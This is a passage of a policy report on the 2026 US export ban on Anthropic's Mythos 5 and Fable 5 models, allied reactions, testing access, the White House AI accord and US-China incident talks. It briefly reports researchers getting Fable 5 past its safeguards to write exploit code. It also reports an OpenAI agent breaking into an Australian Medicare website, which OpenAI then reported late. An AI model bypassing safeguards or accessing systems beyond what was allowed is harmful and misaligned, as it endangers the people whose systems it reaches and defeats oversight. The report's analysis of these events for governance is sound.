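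| 30 June | The government withdraws the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

### Who gave the order

The ban came from the Commerce Department, although press reports attributed it to the State Department, the White House or Trump himself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick threatened criminal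 and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

The White House may still have made the decision, and the British certainly thought the White House could reverse it. But the State Department had no formal part in the decision, so American embassies could hardly have prepared their host governments for it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed it. He said such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review ordinary licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

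No ally has said publicly that Washington consulted or warned it about the ban. Britain, which had the closest technical relationship with Anthropic of any foreign government, spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that one source gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment, and that officials indicated they would more likely lift the ban for everyone than for one country. They eventually lifted it for everyone.

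Lawyers doubt that the order was legal. When someone in Toronto sends a question to Fable 5 and gets an answer, the model stays on Anthropic's computers, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau itself had said "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract much of a model through its answers. The essay responds by comparing this to finished software, which is exempt from the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States even though a skilled person can recover its source code. It also notes that the military intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered Canadians as well as Russians.

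The government withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit, which probably left these questions open, so allies can't count on an American court to stop another ban.

### The American case

Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities but limits them with safeguards, and researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of those safeguards. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5*, relaying a WIRED report, says that the NSA had its own worries about Fable 5 and that the government had discovered that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company with suspected ties to China. Officials feared that Chinese and Russian military intelligence would exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*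 (Kim, 2026).

If officials believed this, they had good reasons to act at once and to refuse exemptions. A Russian officer can rent a server in Manchester, open an account in a British name and look like any other British customer. Anthropic couldn't tell what nationality its users were, so an exemption for Britain would have reopened the models to anyone who could pass for British. Delay was also riskier than haste, because a defender's access could be restored after three weeks, while an attacker would keep whatever they had learned about a power grid. Each additional account also gave someone another chance to distil the model. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical" (reposted by Awesome Capital as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026).

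The case for the ban is much weaker for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Anthropic tested the technique in the Amazon report and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, one of the three Chinese companies the State Department had accused of copying. If that is right, the ban kept nothing from China that it didn't already have. Anthropic wanted this result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's testers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

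Mythos 5 was more dangerous, but its users had already been vetted. If the South Korean company was the problem, Lutnick could have named it in his letter and left the other partners alone. Kessler told Congress only that the department had acted on its "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

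### What the allies lost

Defenders in allied countries lost a tool that could find flaws in their systems before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities. That word may be too strong, since Mythos 5 had been out for three days and few organisations could have depended on it by then. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, but it is unclear whether allied partners could go back to Mythos Preview.

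Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. During the ban, its staff couldn't check whether Amazon's technique was as serious as Washington thought. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off allied institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

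Reports conflict on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access before the ban. The Next Web (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the bodies that the ban cut off, but the same article describes ENISA as only having been in talks. Bloomberg reported, in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), that Anthropic proposed access in late May and that the two sides then argued for months about its scope. ENISA therefore probably lost an offer of access rather than a tool it was using.

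Earlier in June, India had joined a group of about 15 countries with access to Mythos. Its technology secretary, S. Krishnan, asked Washington for assurances that it would not block advanced systems again without warning, according to Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’*. He got the impression that the United States planned to keep access stable for countries it trusts.

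An ordinary customer, like a German manufacturer, could have depended on Fable 5 without knowing it. Many companies reach a model through other software, such as a sales platform that switches to the newest version automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to trace every tool that might be using the banned models.

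Allies also had reason to wonder whether the ban was really about security. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year and was fighting the company in court, yet Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A week after the ban, Trump said that he did not see Anthropic as a threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). None of this shows that the security concern was false, but a foreign official who had read only Lutnick's letter, which gave no reasons, could easily have seen the ban as a continuation of a domestic dispute.

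Even Congress struggled to get the answers that allies needed. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

### Macron, Carney, von der Leyen and the parliamentarians

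Macron wanted access to the models restored. He accepted that they could be dangerous but called the American decision in some respects "a bad thing", according to Financial Express. His main argument, as Japan Today reported it, was that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. He also discussed ways around the ban with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports.

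Carney was more interested in relying less on the models. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he told reporters in Ireland two days after the ban, "but we will have done something wrong if we just accept this." He wanted countries to build their own systems and diversify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke most mildly. At Evian she said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, and she praised American efforts to make companies release them responsibly. She may have been careful because her officials were still negotiating ENISA's access. Members of the European Parliament, who had no such negotiation to protect, were harsher. Besides the remarks by Christophe Grudler and Aura Salla quoted earlier, Salla said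 of the Americans, "They have not shown us any indication that they are reliable partners," according to The Straits Times.

Macron's commercial argument is partly right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital gets 100 units of value a year from an American model, or 70 from a weaker one that it runs itself. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that Washington suddenly cuts off the American model, which would do 400 units of damage. The expected loss is 40 units a year, so the American model is worth only 60 and the hospital should choose the weaker one. But if the hospital spends 10 units a year on keeping the weaker model ready as a backup, and this reduces the damage to 100, the expected loss falls to 10 and the American model is worth 100 − 10 − 10 = 80. The hospital does best to buy the American model and keep a backup, which is closer to Carney's advice than to Macron's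 warning.

### The trusted partners scheme

The scheme that G7 leaders discussed at Evian would have given selected partners outside the United States access to restricted American models. The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to build better cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to a Reuters report of 17 June in The Straits Times. The governments have published almost nothing else about it, and it isn't known how a partner would qualify or what it would have to do in return. Washington would presumably make the final decision, since it controls the export licences.

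Macron expected progress within weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the ban on Mythos 5, but these were more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American according to Chatham House. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The exemption also covered the organisations' foreign employees, so a British engineer at an American bank on the list could use Mythos 5 even though engineers at Britain's own cyber agency could not.

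Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, developers who take part in voluntary testing can work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access to their models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow this route, so the scheme is less voluntary than it sounds.

By December 2026 no government seems to have announced that the G7 scheme exists. Lutnick removed most of the pressure for it when he withdrew the ban on 30 June. Anthropic instead promised the United States earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a common industry standard. The company hoped that this would become a template for global coordination, but it made no similar promise to Britain or the EU. The allies regained access to Fable 5 but learned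 nothing new about its weaknesses.

### Who got access afterwards

Mythos 5 took longer to reach the allies than Fable 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the American government about its international partners. The table shows what access the main British and EU testers had by September 2026, and neither seems to have announced a change since.

| Model | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
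|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Published findings six days after the announcement | No access |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Has tested it | Testing it since September |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Tested it before release | Got access about a week after launch |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | No access before launch | No access |

OpenAI's releases followed a milder version of the June pattern. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, which it called a short-term step. When it launched the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. It is unclear whether that group includes any allied agency, but the British institute and ENISA both got the model itself. Washington did not publicly order OpenAI to exclude foreigners in either case.

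Mythos 5.1 is more worrying for the British because nobody has explained why they didn't get it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organisations, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. No export ban was in force at the time. Anthropic may have been trying to please the administration, or it may have had a practical reason.

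The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collects several reactions. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington now sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy that relies on Britain's AI testing institute for more than two years "is unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision to skip the tests a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. McBride's prediction seems premature, since the British institute had tested Astra only days earlier.

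Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that relies on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and wants governments to make testing mandatory. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to partners it chooses, so if Britain made testing a condition of selling there, the company could decline to choose any British partners.

Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission request access to models that pose systemic risks. Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* describes ENISA's testing as one of the first uses of the new rules. But the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which sounds more like a negotiation than an order. The new power may still have helped, since ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks after the power took effect.

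### What access does for coordination

Allies with access can check American claims themselves. In April the British institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This supported Washington's warnings better than American embassies could have, because a foreign government had run the test itself. When Lutnick cut off everyone's access, including the institute's, he excluded the foreign testers most likely to confirm his concerns.

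Access could also work as a reward, much as help with civilian nuclear technology did for countries that accepted IAEA inspections. The United States could offer restricted models to governments that verify who uses them, protect the accounts and report break-ins within a day. This would give allies a practical reason to adopt the same safeguards, which most of the declarations of 2026 do not.

If governments think that signing American texts gets them American models, they may sign for the access, and their signatures would then be little evidence of what they believe. Financial Express expects Indian organisations on the approved list to keep their access partly because India belongs to Pax Silica. But Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains, and joining it doesn't make an Indian company any better at keeping hackers out of its accounts.

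Britain may already have this problem. Darren Jones guessed that it stayed out of the Call for Control in September to protect the institute's special access to American models. If he was right, Britain was protecting access that Anthropic had withheld three weeks earlier, although a government that sees it is losing access may become more careful.

Published criteria would help, and so would a promise of notice. A University of Surrey press release on the June events recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This is good advice, because no contract with Anthropic could have protected a customer from an order the company had to obey. The US government could break its promise too, but it would at least have to explain itself to the allied government. Even two days' notice would have let allied defenders finish urgent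 work and switch to another model.

### Sovereignty plans before and after the ban

Before the ban, governments had already planned most of the measures that people now associate with it. The European Commission was preparing its technology sovereignty package, with proposed laws on cloud computing, AI and chips and plans for very large computing centres, long before Lutnick wrote his letter. Canada announced its plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies in early June. The French government had already started moving its civil servants from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a French video system, according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had bought the German company Aleph Alpha earlier in the year.

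The reactions that clearly followed the shutdown were mostly statements rather than actions. Asian technology executives used it to promote their own models, and Cohere's chief executive said at Evian that he wanted to extend its partnerships to every G7 country. The clearest official response from Asia was India's request for assurances that it could remain a customer. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands even joined Pax Silica in the month of the ban. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, described Europe's mood as anxiety about its dependence and "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is".

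Money and time explain much of this caution. Critics of the Commission's plans say Europe is years behind its American rivals, so a government that gave up American models in June would have had to use worse ones, which would have hurt its cyber defenders first. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state, called attempts to replace American technology "backward and counterproductive". He has a point about the cost of building everything at home, but few governments were proposing that, and most wanted a second supplier.

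The ban may matter most in debates over laws that had already been proposed, such as the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act. It gives European legislators who want to keep that bill strong, despite Rubio's objections, a real example of what could go wrong.

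## Why allied positions diverge and whether pledges are kept

After the June ban, most allies kept buying American models while they looked for a second supplier. Within a few months the G7 members also split over two declarations on AI, although they largely agreed about hackers and bioweapons. Political scientists explained this kind of behaviour long before anyone negotiated about AI, and three of their explanations fit parts of what happened.

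### Abandonment and entrapment

Glenn Snyder argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) that every ally fears both abandonment and entrapment. Its partner may abandon it by leaving, making a deal with the other side, or failing to help when it matters. Its partner may also entrap it by dragging it into a conflict over interests that it doesn't share or shares only in part. Reducing one risk usually increases the other, because an ally that gives firm support is less likely to be abandoned, but its partner may then take more risks and pull it into a quarrel. Snyder expected the ally that depends more on the partnership to worry more about abandonment.

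In AI, abandonment could mean that an ally loses access to American models, or that the United States and China reach an agreement without consulting it. Entrapment could mean that an ally faces Chinese retaliation, such as the gallium restrictions that followed the Dutch chip rules, for export controls that the United States wanted.

In November 2026, Australia and Singapore signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, and days later their prime ministers met Chinese leaders. Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, while Singapore's Lawrence Wong spoke of practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Both countries seem to have wanted to stay close to Washington while making themselves less likely to suffer from the next dispute over chips.

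This fits Snyder's theory imperfectly. According to the editorial, Australia was the country that agreed to the formal dialogue. It might have been expected to be more careful than Singapore about offending Washington, because it has a defence treaty with the United States and Singapore does not. Both countries also trade heavily with China and would have wanted good relations anyway. Trump was holding his own talks on AI with Xi that week, so he could hardly have called Australia disloyal for doing the same.

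### Who controls the hub

Snyder wrote about military alliances, but a company can lose access to an AI model without any war. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman examine this kind of dependence in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because each new user gains most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

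Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send each other payment messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after pressure from Washington and a change in EU law. Farrell and Newman add that a state that controls such a hub also needs domestic institutions that can use it, and that the United States had better institutions for watching internet traffic than for blocking it.

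The June ban was a clear use of a chokepoint. Anthropic is under American jurisdiction, and the Commerce Department had an export control bureau that could write the letter, though lawyers doubt the law allowed it. The panopticon effect gets less attention. American developers keep records of what their foreign customers ask, and they say these records revealed the distillation campaigns. An allied ministry that uses an American model for sensitive work has to consider who else might read its questions.

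If the theory is right, governments that fear a hub should try to build ways around it. Bitter gives four examples of G7 members doing this: the EU's InvestAI, France's PROQCIMA, Britain's ProQure and Italy's signature of the Volta Declaration. But two of these can't be reactions to the June ban, because France launched PROQCIMA, which pays for quantum computers, in 2024, and the EU launched InvestAI in February 2025. At most, those two show that some governments saw the danger coming or wanted the industry for its own sake.

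Trump may be about to make the dependence worse. On 20 November he said that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The newspaper is owned by the Chinese state, and Trump was speaking at a press conference, not issuing a rule. If he meant it, he was withdrawing the American-built data centres that Rubio had told diplomats to offer in July.

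Farrell and Newman's account applies less to open models. A company in Rotterdam that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers is outside the network, so neither the US nor the Chinese government can disconnect it.

### What governments can get accepted at home

A government may want an agreement and still be unable to make one. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described negotiators as bargaining at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, companies and voters at home who have to accept the result. He called the set of agreements that these domestic groups would accept a "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

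Robert Putnam's main example of how domestic politics affects international agreements was the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn. President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to the world level, and Chancellor Schmidt promised to stimulate the German economy. Both faced opposition at home, but each also had officials who already wanted the policy and couldn't get it through alone. The summit let those officials argue that the policy was part of an international deal, and the governments largely kept their promises.

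Trump's executive order of June 2026 shows how companies can narrow a win-set without a legislative vote. Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), says a draft that Politico published on 22 May would have given the government 90 days to review a new model before release. He says Trump was due to sign it late that month but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised him on AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) confirms that the government asks for only a month under the version Trump signed.

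Suppose the Americans and Europeans had then tried to agree on a common review period, and the European Parliament would accept no less than 20 days. If American companies tolerate up to 90 days, the negotiators can agree on anything from 20 to 90, and splitting the difference gives 55. If the companies tolerate only 30, splitting the difference gives 25. The American negotiator gets a shorter period because his companies won't accept a longer one. But if they refuse anything over 10 days, there is no deal, even if both negotiators want one.

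Putnam's theory probably explains the shortened review better than the other two theories, since neither alliances nor networks changed in those two weeks. It is less clear that the companies constrained Trump. He dislikes regulation himself, so they may only have reminded him of what he already thought.

### EU law and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It addresses some of the same issues as the EU's AI Act. The Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

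| | AI Act, for the most capable models | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Voluntary |
| Who has duties | Any developer that puts such a model on the EU market | The six companies that signed |
| Testing | Developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce serious risks | Companies monitor their models in training and use, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls |
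| Serious incidents | Developers must report them to the authorities without undue delay | The company fixes the problem, with no duty to report it to a government |
| Who supervises | The Commission's AI Office | An internal team and an independent committee of the company's board |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the text names no common auditor or single testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the signatories think it may make sense to turn the steps into law only "over time".

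The accord is weaker than the AI Act in almost every respect, but it does address what models do during training. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies' promise to monitor models at that stage and make sure that they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The Medicare breach was exactly this kind of access. The AI Act mainly applies to models on the European market, and it is doubtful how far its reporting duty would have covered an internal version like the one that broke into the Australian website.

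The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they follow the Act. The code gives them five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty, but it signed the accord a year later. This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because Meta accepted similar principles when no regulator was involved.

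American law is also stricter than the accord suggests. Crowell & Moring describes a series of state laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has passed laws on who may carry them out. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas. A European official who compares the AI Act only with the accord will therefore overestimate how much the two sides differ.

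### What both sides could promise now

Washington can't offer Europe binding duties without Congress, and the Commission can't accept the accord as a substitute for the Act. They could still make at least four promises under their existing law:

1. The White House asks the signatories to send their first report of a serious incident to its own AI institute at the same time as they send it to the AI Office, and to any country whose systems the model reached.
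2. Both governments publish the same definition of an independent auditor, covering money, access to logs and the right to report bad news.
3. Their testers record the same details about each test, using the guidance that the International Network completed in Seoul.
4. Each side gives the other a contact who answers at night.

All of this would take a developer little work, since it would mostly involve sending existing documents to more people. The second promise may be the most urgent. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Government-published standards would probably be safer for the companies than standards they agreed among themselves.

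American secrecy makes the third promise harder to keep. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework under which the government tests new models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). As long as the framework is confidential, a Dutch tester can't tell whether a model that passed in Washington would also have passed in The Hague. The US government could at least show the framework to allied institutes.

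### The American talks with China

While Washington opposed global rules and argued with its allies over chips, it was also starting separate talks with China. American and Chinese officials first met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later that year, the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

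On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had established a regular dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House promised another exchange by November. China confirmed the dialogue and the channel in its own statement, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes as light on details.

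Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first need a system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and find technical staff to run the channel. The White House accord provides none of this. Without a duty to report, the US government could first learn from China that an American AI agent had broken into systems in Shanghai.

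In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after new American chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover much more than nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*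 notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance.

China's published account is vaguer. It promises more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In the state news agency's version, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive. Asked by a reporter what that meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. There seems to be no public sign that the incident channel was working by early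 December.

### Where this leaves the allies

No allied government seems to have said that Washington consulted it about the dialogue or the channel. Alicia García Herrero, an economist, wrote in The Brussels Times that Europe "is not part of the conversation". That may be too strong, because Bessent took part in Macron's meeting on AI the day before he gave his speech about China, and could have told allied leaders there what he planned. But in October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and its list of groups to work with includes religious organisations and no foreign governments.

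Allied diplomats had larger worries than AI before Shenzhen. Головне в Україні, a Ukrainian site that retells a Politico report, describes Europeans who feared a deal over Ukraine and an Asian diplomat who called a Chinese offer on Taiwan's future an "absolute nightmare". Nobody in the article mentions AI. Allies who depend on Washington for their defence may therefore not want to use up goodwill by demanding to join talks about AI incidents.

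One serious argument is that these talks make allied coordination less relevant. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable models, so the two governments could address most of the danger without involving anyone else. Trump already describes the two countries as the only leading players. If he and Xi agreed on a testing standard, allies could choose whether to adopt it, but their own declarations would matter little. Senior officials also have limited time, and the hours Bessent spends on talks with Beijing leave him fewer for Paris.

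The opposing argument is that a channel between the United States and China would leave out other countries harmed by AI incidents. When OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian website, Australia would have learned nothing about it through such a channel. The United States proposed the channel for incidents that threaten national security, presumably its own or China's, so it might not cover an agent that shut down a hospital in Rotterdam.

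The Cold War offers a precedent for superpower talks giving allies more reason to coordinate. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on intercontinental missiles but not on the Soviet SS-20s that could reach Western Europe, so the allies had to make sure that someone raised their problem. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt complained about the gap in a speech in London in 1977. NATO later set up a consultative group in which American negotiators heard the allies' views throughout the talks that led to the 1987 treaty banning missiles like the SS-20.

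Allies could also supply what Triolo says is missing. EU law already requires incident reporting, and testers in the International Network have worked out how to compare results. If the Americans need a threshold for telling China about an incident, they could start with one that ten governments have already discussed. Australia's new dialogue with Beijing might preserve some contact if the next chip dispute ends the American dialogue.

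So far the second case is stronger, mainly because the American and Chinese governments have agreed on so little. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, the former official who warned about chip sales to Chinese subsidiaries, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is wrong and the two governments agree on real limits for frontier models, the allies will have much less influence.

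### How the G7 Research Group scores promises

A promise to an ally matters only if the government then does something it would not otherwise have done. The G7 Research Group, to which Bitter belongs, has for decades measured part of this by checking whether members keep their commitments. Its analysts, many of them students, select some of a summit's commitments, often about twenty, and look for public evidence of what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The group averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

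Suppose that five of the G7's seven countries fully keep a promise on AI and score +1 each, two partly keep it and score 0, and the EU does nothing and scores −1. The average for the eight members is 0.5, which is published as 75 per cent. If all eight had only partly kept the promise, the published figure would be 50 per cent, which readers could take to mean that half of them had kept it.

The method is open and lets anyone compare summits, but it has several weaknesses for AI:

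- It gives credit for a policy that a government had planned before the summit.
- It relies on public evidence, so it would miss finance ministries that shared a warning in private.
- A vague promise is easier to keep than a precise one.
- The analysts score only a sample, and AI may be in it one year and out the next.

Under this method, a single meeting of finance ministers might give every member a full score on the Evian paragraph on frontier models. The final score isn't due until around the 2027 summit. The share of digital commitments that Bitter reports for Kananaskis is based on the promises made there and doesn't measure whether members kept them.

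### Whether the companies kept theirs

The most testable promises of the AI summits came from companies, which agreed at Seoul to publish their safety policies by the Paris summit of February 2025. In 2025, when about twenty companies had signed up, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, including most of the leading American developers. Companies also promised to follow their policies, but no government seems to have commissioned an audit of whether they do.

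In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises because it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google had at first described the model as experimental, and said it was honouring its commitments. The Seoul text was unclear on whether an experimental model that anyone could use counted as released, so the dispute was not a clear test of whether Google had kept its promises.

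The fullest audit of similar promises covers those companies made to the Biden White House from 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 scored zero.

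These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, because the details could help an attacker. Still, an ally that has only public information knows no more than the auditors did.

### Why governments and companies break promises

Scholars of treaties have debated since the 1990s what a good compliance record means. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally mean to keep their agreements, because they negotiate texts that suit them and because following a settled rule is easier than repeatedly reconsidering it. When states fail to comply, it is usually because the text is unclear, they lack staff or money, or the change takes time. Punishment rarely helps with such problems, so Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, regular reporting and technical help.

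In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suspect that states comply with agreements so often because most agreements require little more than states would have done anyway. They define an agreement's depth as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so stronger punishment is needed to deter them.

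A hypothetical case shows why the depth of a pledge matters. Without a pledge, ten developers would each test a new model for 20 days. If they all promise 25 days and keep the promise, compliance is 100 per cent and testing increases by 50 days in total. If they all promise 60 days but only four keep the promise and the rest still test for 20, compliance is 40 per cent but testing increases by 160 days. Ranking the pledges by compliance would put the first far above the second, even though the second adds more testing.

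Both sides could find support in the Medicare breach. Chayes and Chayes would point to OpenAI's slow discovery of the intrusion and the lack of an agreed place to send the warning, which are failures of capacity and clarity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would point to the month that OpenAI then waited, since telling the Australians early would have caused it some embarrassment and the law did not penalize waiting.

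Australia's planned reporting law should help show which of the two explanations is right. If companies start reporting within days once they have a clear deadline and an address to report to, but before anyone pays a fine, that would support Chayes and Chayes. If reports stay slow until the first large fine, that would support their critics.

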